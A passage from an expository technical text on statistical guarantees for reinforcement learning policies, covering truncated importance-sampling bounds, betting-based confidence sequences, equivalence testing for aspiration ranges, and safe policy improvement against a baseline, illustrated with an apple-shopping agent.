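Thomas and colleagues solved this by replacing every weighted return above a threshold $c$ with $c$ itself. Let $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$, and let $\bar Y$ and $V$ be the sample mean and variance of the $n$ values $Y_i$. With a single threshold, their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mu(\pi_e)\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

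The bound holds because each $Y_i$ is at most $X_i$, so the mean of the truncated values is at most $\mu(\pi_e)$. Any lower bound on that mean is therefore also a lower bound on $\mu(\pi_e)$. The truncated values lie between 0 and $c$, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to them with range $c$ instead of $10^{9.4}$. Truncation biases the estimate downward, which keeps a lower bound valid but could make an upper bound too low.

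A large $c$ makes the last term large, while a small $c$ lowers the mean too much. In the mountain-car data, the best $c$ was around 100, where the last term lowers the bound by less than 0.01. The threshold $c$ must not depend on the values it truncates, for the same reason that a candidate policy must not depend on the safety data. Thomas and colleagues therefore use 1/20 of the episodes to find the $c$ with the highest predicted bound, and compute the actual bound on the other 19/20.

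All four bounds in the table below use the same 100,000 mountain-car episodes. Anderson's inequality is an older bound that depends on the largest observed value, not the largest possible one.

| Method | 95% lower bound on the expected return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated bound (Theorem 1) | 0.154 |

Only the last two bounds are informative, and the truncated bound is much closer to the sample mean of 0.191. It also allows episodes from several behaviour policies, each with its own threshold, whereas Anderson's inequality requires identically distributed values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents the truncated bound as the standard construction and stresses that it is one-sided.

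### An advertising test

The second experiment used a simulator that Adobe fitted to data from a large company's website. The agent chose between two classes of advertisement at each of 20 steps, and the return was the number of clicks, which were rare. Thomas and colleagues ran each policy for a million simulated episodes and found an average return of 0.0765 for the existing policy and about 0.086 for a proposed replacement.

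With two million episodes from the existing policy, the 95% lower bound for the replacement was 0.077. This certified a gain of less than 1%, when the true gain was about 12%. Thomas and colleagues note that so small a guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. After five million episodes, the bound had risen to 0.0803, a certified gain of 5%. Collecting this much data is feasible for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but not for a household that shops once a week.

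Better estimators can reduce these numbers. The return is a sum over steps, and an action can't affect earlier rewards. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each step's reward by the probability ratios for only the actions up to that step, leaving out later ratios that would add noise. In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) applied a normalized version of this estimator to another advertising problem. 100,000 episodes were enough for him to certify a click rate of at least 0.447% for the new policy, compared with 0.432% for the existing one. The new policy's true rate was about 0.496%.

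Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) also use the truncated bound in *Hi-CoLA*, to control buses that may leave their route to pick up passengers. They compute the bound for many small variations of an existing policy, train a neural network to predict it from the policy's parameters, and adjust the policy to raise the prediction. This makes the search much faster, but the network only approximates the bound. Certifying the resulting policy would require computing the bound itself on data not used in the search.

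### From a bound to a better policy

Like Hoeffding's inequality, these bounds apply only to a policy fixed in advance. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, notes that nearly all work on off-policy confidence intervals makes this assumption. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addressed the problem with the data split and single safety test that Seldonian algorithms later applied to general constraints. The paper's constraint is a minimum expected return, and its method uses one fifth of the episodes to choose the candidate policy.

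If the search finds no policy that is predicted to pass, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound. To keep the predictions from being too optimistic when there are few episodes, the algorithm can limit the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and the new policy's share is one half, the mixture takes that action with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation on the candidate data determines the share.

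On mountain car, with the initial policy's estimated performance as the floor and δ = 0.05, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 episodes. It produced safe improvements from 900 episodes, or from 400 with the restricted search. These counts are far below the millions in the advertising study, partly because mountain car leaves so much room for improvement. The search also avoids candidates whose weighted returns would vary too much to pass, whereas evaluating a given policy means accepting whatever weights it produces.

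Thomas and colleagues measured error rates below 0.6% on mountain car and zero in a small gridworld and an advertising problem, against a permitted 5%. They tested a version of the procedure that runs repeatedly and reuses its test data, whose strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. The results therefore show that the bounds tend to be cautious, but they don't directly test the one-off procedure. The advertising curves also average only ten trials, too few to check a 5% error rate reliably.

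### Strict bounds, *t*-tests and the bootstrap

The same paper compares the truncated bound with two approximate alternatives. One is the *t*-test from the last section, applied to weighted returns. The other is the bootstrap, which draws many samples from the recorded values with replacement, computes the mean of each, and takes a lower bound from the distribution of these means. Thomas and colleagues used 2,000 resamples and a variant called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew.

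They tested all three on a distribution with a long upper tail, drawing between 20 and 2,000 values at a time and repeating each trial 100,000 times. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the strict bound never failed. The *t*-test's failure rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. BCa's failure rate stayed close to 5% throughout, and was slightly above 5% in a run of a million trials in Thomas's dissertation.

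The *t*-test was too lenient with the shopping plan in the last section because the rare outcomes were bad and a sample could miss them. It was cautious here because importance weighting usually produces many small values and a few huge ones, and a sample that misses the huge ones makes the policy look worse than it is. This makes a lower bound more likely to hold, but it isn't guaranteed to happen in every problem.

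The approximate methods need much less data. In the repeated version of the algorithm, BCa found improvements after as few as 50 episodes. *Bootstrapping with Models*, a 2016 paper that combines the bootstrap with learned models of the environment, says that a bootstrap bound approximates the permitted error rate, while a concentration bound keeps the error rate below it. The concentration bound has a finite-sample guarantee, so it holds for any number of episodes. The guarantees of the *t*-test and the bootstrap are asymptotic, so their error rates approach δ as the data grow but may exceed it at any particular data set size.

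### Long episodes

No choice of bound removes the main weakness of importance sampling. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions. The behaviour policy tosses a fair coin at every step, and the evaluated policy is deterministic. If each episode has 20 steps, a recorded episode matches all of the evaluated policy's choices with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Its weight is $2^{20}$ if it matches and zero otherwise. With 100,000 recorded episodes, there is a 91% chance that none match, in which case the estimated return is zero. A 95% chance of at least one match requires more than three million episodes.

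If the ratio of the evaluated policy's action probabilities to the behaviour policy's can reach $C$ at any step, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C^H$ for episodes of $H$ steps. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Importance sampling remains practical only if $C$ is close to 1, which keeps the two policies similar. For example, a ratio of at most 1.05 gives a weight of at most 2.7 after 20 steps.

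### Using a model without relying on it

A rough model of the environment can reduce the noise without endangering the estimate. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model's predictions of the evaluated policy's future return, $\hat V(s)$ for a state and $\hat Q(s,a)$ for an action, and use importance weights only to correct them. Working backwards from the end of an episode, and leaving out discounting, they compute

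$$\hat X_t=\hat V(s_t)+\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\bigl[r_t+\hat X_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. If the predictions come from separate data, the corrections cancel the model's errors on average, so $\hat X_1$ is unbiased even if the model is wrong.

For the bus plan, the plain weighted returns had a variance of 23. The doubly robust estimate has a variance of about 9.4 when its predictions come from a correct model, and 12.5 when the model wrongly puts the bus's probability of arriving at 1/3. The mean is 2.5 apples in all three cases, so the model's error increases the variance but doesn't bias the estimate.

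The remaining variance comes from the environment, in this case the bus. Jiang and Li proved that if we assume nothing about the environment except that observations and actions are discrete, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than their doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions. The doubly robust estimator is therefore still subject to the curse of horizon.

Strict bounds also apply to this estimator, since it averages independent values with a known range. The truncated bound does not apply directly, because the values can be negative. With the correct model, for example, a trip on which the bus fails gets a value of −5 apples. Jiang and Li consider strict intervals too pessimistic for most practical uses and rely on normal approximations, which lack the finite-sample guarantee. In their mountain-car experiment, this version accepted much better policies than importance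 sampling. With 5,000 episodes and deliberately bad candidates, it was about as safe as importance sampling.

Self-normalized importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes. The estimate then always lies within the range of the observed returns and usually varies much less, but it is biased. If only one episode has a non-zero weight, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return that episode earned under the behaviour policy.

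Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a finite-sample lower bound that accounts for this bias. In their experiments, it was tighter than the competing bounds. It covers only contextual bandits, where each episode has a single decision, and its proof assumes that in each situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0.

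### Bounds from betting

Betting provides another way to get strict bounds. To test whether the expected return exceeds some value $\nu$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money. Before each episode, the gambler stakes a fraction $b$ of their wealth on a ticket that pays $X/\nu$ per unit staked. After $n$ episodes their wealth is

$$W_n(\nu)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(1-b_i+b_i\,\frac{X_i}{\nu}\Bigr).$$

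If the true mean is $\nu$ or less, no ticket is worth more on average than it costs. By Ville's inequality, the gambler's wealth then has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, so reaching it is strong evidence that the mean is higher than $\nu$. The lower bound is the smallest $\nu$ for which the gambler's wealth has not reached 1/δ.

Suppose the household uses its record of random trips to test whether the bus plan averages more than two apples, and bets 4% of its wealth on each trip. A weighted return of 13.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.23, a return of 9 by 1.14, and a return of 0 by 0.96. If the plan's true average is 2.5 apples, the wealth typically reaches 20, enough for 95% confidence, after about 520 trips. With Hoeffding's inequality, the household would need about 1,090 trips with an average weighted return of 2.5 to reach the same confidence.

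In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) spread the initial money over all possible fixed stakes instead of choosing one. Their lower bound has a finite-sample guarantee and requires neither a threshold $c$ nor an upper limit on the weighted returns. They developed it for contextual bandits, but it holds for any independent, non-negative values with a common mean, including the weighted returns of longer episodes. For values with a known range, *STaR-Bets* (2025) gives finite-sample intervals whose width approaches the best possible as the sample grows.

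Ville's inequality covers every sample size at once, so the household may check the bound after each trip and stop as soon as the plan passes. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary Hoeffding bound. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) developed bounds that allow this repeated checking for single decisions, and *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses them to find the best of several policies.

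Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, extended the approach to tasks with many steps by using per-decision weights. They train a candidate in a simulator and test it on episodes that an existing safe policy produced in the real environment. An inaccurate simulator may produce candidates that fail the test, but it does not weaken the guarantee. Because they bound a cost from above, truncating large weights would bias the result in the unsafe direction. Their finite-sample guarantee therefore assumes that the weights never exceed a known maximum, which is realistic only if the candidate stays close to the existing policy.

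### Using the states

In the coin-flip example, the data contain far more information than importance sampling extracts. A thousand episodes include about 10,000 uses of each action in the same state, which is plenty to estimate each action's average reward and hence the return of any policy. Importance sampling does not use this information because it compares whole sequences of actions without accounting for the state they share.

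In *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) use the states in the data to bound the return. They find the lowest and highest expected returns among all value functions in a chosen class that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. This doesn't require knowing the behaviour policy and avoids the product of ratios. The bounds hold for finite samples, but only if the chosen class contains the true value function. Jiang and Li point out that one generally can't tell from the data how large an error such an assumption causes.

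*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that, for episodes of $H$ steps, the number of episodes needed grows with $H^7$ instead of exponentially if expected returns are linear in known features and the data cover the situations the evaluated policy would reach. This is a large improvement for long episodes. For 20 steps, however, $H^7$ is 1.28 billion, while $2^{20}$ is only about a million. Ignoring all other factors, $H^7$ is smaller than $2^H$ only from 37 steps on. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical problems may need much less data.

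Other recent methods have only asymptotic guarantees. Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains*, estimate the transition probabilities and resample from the estimated model. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark, the coverage of their intervals was often close to the nominal level, even with limited data. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that its intervals are valid in the limit, and the no-harm guarantee in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) is asymptotic too.

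Jiang and Xie warn that asymptotic results can hide an exponential dependence on episode length. In the coin-flip example, even the *t*-test on plain weighted returns is valid in the limit. But with 100,000 episodes, there is a 91% chance that every weighted return is zero. The test then gives a 95% interval from zero to zero, whatever the policy's true return.

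## What changes when the return must fall in a range instead of above a floor?

The bounds in the last section limit a policy's expected return from below, but an aspiration also limits it from above. A household that wants about 2.5 apples per trip gains little from a certificate that the agent averages at least 2.25, because an agent that always brings six would earn that certificate too. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, a plan that always brings six apples passes the 2.25 floor after four trips. A plan whose average must fall between 2.25 and 2.75 is never more than 0.25 apples from the nearer limit, so certifying it takes far more data.

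Statisticians solved the basic problem decades ago, for drug trials. The application to aspirations and all the apple calculations below are our own.

### Two tests, one probability of error

Let the aspiration be the range from $\underline e$ to $\overline e$. A policy $\theta$ with expected return $\mu(\theta)$ is acceptable if it satisfies two constraints:

$$g_1(\theta)=\underline e-\mu(\theta)\le 0,\qquad g_2(\theta)=\mu(\theta)-\overline e\le 0.$$

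The safety test computes a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on the candidate's expected return, each wrong with probability at most δ. It returns the candidate if $L\ge\underline e$ and $U\le\overline e$, and NSF otherwise.

Running two tests, each at level δ, keeps the total error at δ rather than 2δ. If the candidate's mean is below the range, it can pass only if $L\ge\underline e>\mu$, so the lower bound must be wrong, which happens with probability at most δ. If its mean is above the range, the upper bound must be wrong, again with probability at most δ. The mean can't be both below and above the range, so only one of these errors is possible for any given candidate. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) gives the same reason for not correcting the two levels.

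The argument extends to aspirations with several metrics. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) states that a procedure that passes only if all its component tests pass has the error level of its most lenient test. An unacceptable candidate violates at least one constraint, so it must pass the test for that constraint to be accepted. A household that sets a range for apples and another for money spent can therefore run four tests, each at level δ, and keep a total error of δ. This requires a single candidate, chosen without looking at the safety data. However, each extra test gives an acceptable policy another chance to fail.

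The certificate covers only the claim that the mean lies in the aspiration range. The claim that the mean lies between $L$ and $U$ can be wrong with probability up to 2δ. At δ = 0.05, the household can be 95% confident that the mean is in the aspiration range, but only 90% confident that it is between $L$ and $U$.

### The origin in drug trials

Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined how regulators decide whether two formulations of a drug, such as a generic and the original, reach the bloodstream to about the same extent. The usual method tested the hypothesis that the two did not differ. Regulators counted them as equivalent if the test did not reject that hypothesis and the study had an estimated chance of at least 80% of detecting a difference that mattered.

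This method could reject equivalence because the data were precise. In one of Schuirmann's examples, the true difference has to lie within 20 units of zero. An observed difference of 10 counts as equivalent with a standard error of 6, but not with a standard error of 2. The more precise study fails because it shows that the difference is not zero, even though the difference only has to be within the allowed range. The method's real error rate also varied with the size and precision of the study, and could reach 6% in a small study and 9.6% in a larger one.

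Schuirmann recommended two one-sided *t*-tests, one against each limit, each at the chosen significance level. At a 5% level, this is the same as checking that an ordinary 90% confidence interval lies inside the limits. For a given estimate, more precise data never make the tests harder to pass.

A household could easily make the older mistake by approving any plan whose average "does not differ significantly from 2.5", a test that almost every plan would pass after two or three trips.

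### Why no data can certify an exact value

The apple-shopping agent originally aimed for exactly 2.5 apples. That target is a range of zero width, so it would require $L=U=2.5$, which neither Hoeffding's inequality nor other tests can give.

The bus plan averages $3.75q$ apples if the bus arrives with probability $q$, so it is on target only if $q=2/3$. If $q=2/3+\eta$ for some tiny $\eta>0$, the plan is off target, and any test that approves off-target plans with probability at most 5% must obey that limit here. Over $n$ trips, changing $q$ from $2/3+\eta$ to $2/3$ changes the probability of any set of records by at most $n\eta$, so the test approves the on-target plan with probability at most $0.05+n\eta$. Since $\eta$ can be as small as we like, this probability is at most 5%, which a household could match by ignoring its data and approving one plan in twenty at random.

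If every distribution that should pass a test is a limit of distributions that should fail, no test can pass the former more often than it is allowed to pass the latter. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, trace this general result to the 1950s.

The same reasoning applies at the edges of a range. A plan that averages exactly 2.75 apples is acceptable, but it passes at most 5% of the time because plans just above that average must not pass more often than that. The algorithm should therefore look for a candidate near the middle of the range, whereas with a floor it can move further from the limit by aiming higher.

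Certifying from data that the mean return stays below a ceiling also requires a known maximum return. A floor doesn't require one when returns can't be negative, because unseen large returns would only raise the mean. Bertanha and Moreira recount that Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no finite confidence interval for a mean is valid if the data may come from distributions without any limits. Suppose the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of coming home with three million apples. This would add three apples to its average, yet a record of 3,840 trips would contain such a trip with probability of only about 0.4%. The household can rule out such a trip because it knows that the agent buys at most two packs.

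### How many trips the apples take

Suppose the household accepts any average between 2.25 and 2.75 apples, permits an error of δ = 0.05, and tests a plan on trips made under that plan. Returns lie between 0 and 6, so each of Hoeffding's one-sided bounds is $6\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$ away from the sample mean. Both bounds can fit inside the range only if this margin is at most 0.25:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{6^2\,\ln 20}{2\times 0.25^2}\approx 862.8.$$

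The household needs at least 863 trips, or more than 16 years of weekly shopping. Even then, the sample mean has to be almost exactly 2.5. Because apples come in packs of three, the shortest record that can pass has 864 trips and exactly 720 packs.

A plan that is exactly on target will rarely have such a perfect record, so a realistic requirement must leave room for chance. With probability at least 95%, the sample mean lies within $6\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$ of the true mean, by the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. An on-target plan therefore passes at least 95% of the time if

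$$6\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}+6\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}\ \le\ 0.25,$$

which takes about 3,840 trips, or 74 years. Halving the range to 2.5 ± 0.125 quadruples both numbers, to 3,452 and about 15,360. Being slightly off-centre is also expensive. For a plan that averages 2.6 apples, with only 0.15 to spare on one side, the same method gives about 9,590 trips.

The 3,840 trips are enough for any on-target plan, however much its returns vary. The plan that mixes walking with staying in has a variance of only 1.25, so it needs about 1,450 trips for the same pass rate, according to a normal approximation.

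Bounds that use the variance can reduce these numbers further. The empirical Bernstein inequality has the same margin as the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues when the threshold $c$ is 6, the largest possible return, so that no returns are truncated. The table gives the number of trips at which each method's margin first falls to 0.25, assuming the sample variance equals the true variance.

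| Plan averaging 2.5 apples | Variance | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | *t*-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay in | 1.25 | 863 | 471 | 56 |
| Bus | 4.25 | 863 | 866 | 186 |
| Maximize or minimize throughout | 8.75 | 863 | 1,417 | 381 |

The empirical Bernstein inequality nearly halves the number of trips required for the steadiest plan but increases it for the most erratic one. The *t*-test requires fewer trips in every row, although its error rate is only approximately δ. To pass 95% of the time, the walking plan needs about 800 trips with the empirical Bernstein inequality and about 260 with the *t*-test. The household has a practical reason to prefer plans with a small spread, because they are the easiest to certify.

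### An upper bound from another policy's data

*Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) points out that, for data recorded under a different policy, importance-weighted estimates always have a light lower tail but can have a very heavy upper tail. This makes the mean easier to bound from below than from above.

The truncated bound can't simply be turned around, since truncation could make an upper bound too low. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, instead bound how far the return falls short of its maximum. Scale returns so that they lie between 0 and 1, and weight $1-R$ instead of $R$. If the behaviour policy can produce every episode that the evaluated policy can, the weights average 1, so

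$$\mathbb E\bigl[w(\tau)\,(1-R(\tau))\bigr]=1-\mu(\pi_e).$$

The values $w(1-R)$ are never negative, so any method for lower-bounding the mean of nonnegative values applies to them, including truncation. If $L'$ is a lower bound on their mean, then $U=1-L'$ is an upper bound on $\mu(\pi_e)$. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* calls this the mirroring trick.

For the apples, the household weights $6-R$, the number of apples by which a trip falls short of six. It evaluates the bus plan using the same record as in the last section, in which the agent chose at random among its options.

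| Recorded episode | Probability | Weight | Shortfall from six | Weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arrives, one pack | 1/9 | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Bus arrives, two packs | 1/9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus fails | 1/9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Walk or stay in | 2/3 | 0 | 0, 3 or 6 | 0 |

The weighted shortfalls average 3.5, which correctly puts the expected return at 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 apples. Their variance is 44 and their maximum is 18, compared with 23 and 13.5 for the weighted returns, so the upper bound is looser than the lower one. With Hoeffding's inequality, the upper bound's margin falls to 0.25 only after 7,765 trips, nine times as many as when the agent follows the plan itself.

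Chandak and colleagues prove a more general version, which subtracts any fixed constant from the return before weighting it and adds the constant back afterwards. Subtracting the maximum return gives the upper bound above, and subtracting the minimum gives the lower bound. One can also subtract the target. With a target of 2.5 apples, this reduces the variance to about 9.9 and the range of values to 12.75, and both margins reach 0.25 after 3,896 trips. Truncating the large values still gives a valid lower bound, but the values can now fall below zero, to as low as −2.5 times the largest weight, so the bound depends on that weight. The method therefore suits short episodes with a known maximum weight.

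Mirroring also works with the betting bounds. One gambler bets that the mean return is above the lower limit, and another bets that the mean shortfall is large enough to put the mean return below the upper limit. The household may check after every trip and stop once each gambler's wealth has reached 1/δ, even if at different times. The chance of accepting an unacceptable policy remains at most δ, because at least one gambler is then betting on a false claim.

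### When the data miss some trajectories

So far the behaviour policy could produce every episode that the evaluated policy can. Let $m$ be the probability, under the evaluated policy, of episodes that the behaviour policy never produces. Such episodes are missing from the data however long the household records. With returns between 0 and 1, the weighted returns then have the mean

$$\mathbb E[wR]=\sum_{\tau\ \text{possible in the data}}\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_e)\,R(\tau),$$

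which leaves out the missing episodes' contribution to $\mu(\pi_e)$. That contribution is at least zero, so a lower bound remains valid, as Thomas and colleagues prove in an appendix.

The same argument works for the upper bound. The weighted shortfalls also leave out the missing episodes, and since shortfalls can't be negative, their mean is at most $1-\mu(\pi_e)$. Together, this gives

$$\mathbb E[wR]\ \le\ \mu(\pi_e)\ \le\ 1-\mathbb E[w(1-R)]=\mathbb E[wR]+m.$$

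The lower bound counts every missing episode as a return of zero, and the upper bound counts it as one. With unlimited data, the bounds approach the two ends of this inequality, which are $m$ apart. For any amount of data, the gap between $L$ and $U$ is at least $m$ with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The gap is $6m$ apples and the household's range is only 0.5 apples wide, so a policy that gives missing episodes a probability above 1/12 can hardly ever be certified. Suppose the recorded agent never took the bus, and a candidate takes it on one day in ten. The bounds stay at least 0.6 apples apart, however many trips the recorded agent makes. This may not matter for a floor. If the candidate buys two packs on the other nine days in ten, those days alone contribute 5.4 apples to its average, well above a floor of 2.25.

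In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) find the same width for problems with a single decision. They split a policy's value into a part that the data can identify and a part that the data can't. If only the range of outcomes is known, the second part adds that range times the missing probability to the width. Further assumptions can reduce the width. For example, if similar situations lead to similar outcomes, the recorded cases limit what can happen in the unrecorded ones. The certificate then depends on the assumed degree of similarity.

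The household can check for missing episodes by averaging the weights, whose expected value is $1-m$. An average well below 1 suggests that some episodes are missing, but when episodes are long, the average may also be low because the sample lacks a few rare, enormous weights.

Subtracting the target before weighting is dangerous when episodes are missing from the data. It treats each missing episode as if it brought the target of 2.5 apples, so an untested policy can look closer to its target than it is. If all of a candidate's episodes are missing, every weight is zero and the estimate is exactly 2.5.

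Mirroring, in contrast, works well in the coin-flip example at the end of the last section, where the *t*-test could give an interval from zero to zero. If no recorded episode matches the evaluated policy, all weighted returns and weighted shortfalls are zero. The lower bound is then 0 and the upper bound is 1, as they should be, because the sample contains no information about this policy.

### Importance weights for an agent with a moving aspiration

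The weights require the probability of each recorded action under the evaluated policy. For an aspiration agent, this probability depends on its current aspiration as well as the current state. Suppose the apple agent aims for 3.5 apples and tosses a fair coin to choose between walking and taking the bus, both of which can meet that target. After walking, it reaches the market with an aspiration of 3.5 and buys two packs with probability 1/6. After a bus ride, it arrives with an aspiration of 5.25, to make up for the days when the bus fails, and buys two packs with probability 3/4.

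Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, meaning all states so far and all earlier actions. The weight becomes

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

The environment's probabilities cancel as before, because they are the same under both policies. To compute the numerator, the household replays each recorded episode through the agent's algorithm:

1. Start with the initial aspiration.
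2. At each recorded state, compute the probability that the agent would take the recorded action. If the agent picks its pair of under- and over-achieving actions at random, average over the possible pairs.
3. Update the aspiration as if the agent had taken the recorded action and reached the recorded next state.
4. Stop if the probability is zero, since the whole weight is then zero. Otherwise continue to the end and multiply the probabilities.

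In the random record, each combination of travel method and number of packs had probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, given that the agent reached the market. Walking and buying two packs gets a weight of (1/2 × 1/6)/(1/6) = 0.5. Taking the bus and buying two packs gets (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/6) = 2.25. Over all episodes, the weighted returns average 3.5 apples.

The household could average over the history and buy two packs at the market with a single probability, 0.4 in this example. This also gives the right expected return, but the household can compute 0.4 only if it knows how often the bus arrives.

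The replay uses the agent's own model of the bus because the aim is to reproduce what the agent would do. If that model is wrong, the weighted returns will still average to what the agent actually achieves, and a policy that misses its range will still fail the test with probability at least 1 − δ.

Some agents also make random choices that the record does not show, such as a coin toss at the start of an episode that affects several later actions. For the evaluated policy, the household can multiply the action probabilities for each outcome of the toss and then average the products. Averaging the probabilities at each step before multiplying would generally give the wrong weight. For the behaviour policy, Chandak and colleagues note that only the probabilities of the recorded actions are needed, so the agent can store them as it acts.

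Aspiration agents are poor sources of data for evaluating other policies. If Algorithm 1 picks its pair of actions by a fixed rule, it gives positive probability to at most two actions at each step. The agent that always takes the bus leaves no record of walking, so its data are missing episodes that any plan involving walking could produce. To collect useful data, the agent would have to pick its pairs at random from a wide range.

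### What repeated NSFs can't tell the household

Suppose the agent can no longer walk to the market and the bus arrives only one time in three. Its feasible interval is [0, 2], so no policy can average 2.5 apples. An agent with a correct model works this out before leaving home, but a household that relies on the safety test gets an NSF for almost every candidate.

An NSF is ambiguous with a floor, and more so with a range. Below 863 trips, Hoeffding's test returns NSF for every possible record, so the result contains no information about the plan. Missing episodes can have the same effect at any sample size. Schuirmann similarly notes that a drug study that fails to show equivalence does not show a difference, and that a later study of the same products may still succeed.

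The bounds can give more information than the verdict. If $U$ is below 2.25, the household can be 95% confident that this candidate brings too few apples. But to show that the target is unreachable, it must rule out every policy. If there are $k$ possible policies, it can test each at level δ/$k$ and may be able to rule them all out. If the policies vary continuously, it needs bounds on the highest and lowest expected returns that any policy could achieve, which it can get, for example, by learning a model of the environment.

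## How does safe policy improvement fall back on a trusted policy?

A household that gets "No Solution Found" still needs apples, and it often has a shopping plan that works tolerably well. Safe policy improvement starts from such a baseline policy, $\pi_b$, and uses recorded data to look for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(\mu(\pi)\ge\mu(\pi_b)-\zeta\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Here ζ (zeta) is the loss in expected return that the user will tolerate, and the probability is again over data sets. With ζ = 0, this is a Seldonian constraint with $g(\pi)=\mu(\pi_b)-\mu(\pi)$. The baseline is usually also the behaviour policy, which produced the data. The methods all assume that a higher return is always better, so in this section the household wants as many apples as possible.

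A Seldonian safety test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. If a candidate changes what the agent does in ten states and there is little data for one of them, it may fail the test, and the household loses the other nine improvements. The methods below can keep the baseline policy in some states and depart from it in others. To do so, they estimate a model of the environment, which importance sampling does not need.

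### Planning for the worst compatible model

The simplest estimate of a transition probability is the observed frequency. If the agent took the bus 100 times and arrived 65 times, the estimate is 0.65. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) consider a set of models around this estimated model that are compatible with the data. A model is in the set if, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the absolute differences between its next-state probabilities and the estimates sum to at most $e(s,a)$. This sum is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common.

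For a state-action pair with $N$ independent samples, they set

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\ln\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The total difference is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. There are $2^{|S|}$ such sets, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for each. Adding up the error probabilities over all sets and all state-action pairs gives at most δ, so the true model lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ.

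A robust MDP is an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities. A cautious planner picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set. It can then adopt that policy if the policy's worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return, and otherwise keep the baseline.

This test is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the household's current plan is to take the bus and buy one pack, which brings in $3q$ apples on average if the bus arrives with probability $q$. The candidate is the bus plan from the first section, which averages $3.75q$. After about 364 recorded rides with an estimate of 0.65, the household knows that $q$ lies between 0.55 and 0.75 (with three states, three actions and δ = 0.05). The candidate fails the test because its worst case, 2.06 apples at $q = 0.55$, is below the baseline's best case, 2.25 apples at $q = 0.75$. But both plans use the same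 bus, so $q$ is the same for both, and the candidate averages $0.75q$ more apples than the baseline, which is at least 0.41 for any $q$ in this range.

Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within the same model and choose the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M}\ \bigl[\mu(\pi,M)-\mu(\pi_b,M)\bigr],$$

where $M$ ranges over the compatible models and $\mu(\pi,M)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in model $M$. The baseline itself scores zero, so the solution never scores less. If the true model is in the set, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline, with no need for a margin ζ.

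The best solution may have to randomize. In one example with two compatible models, one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first model and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin gains 1/2 on average in both models.

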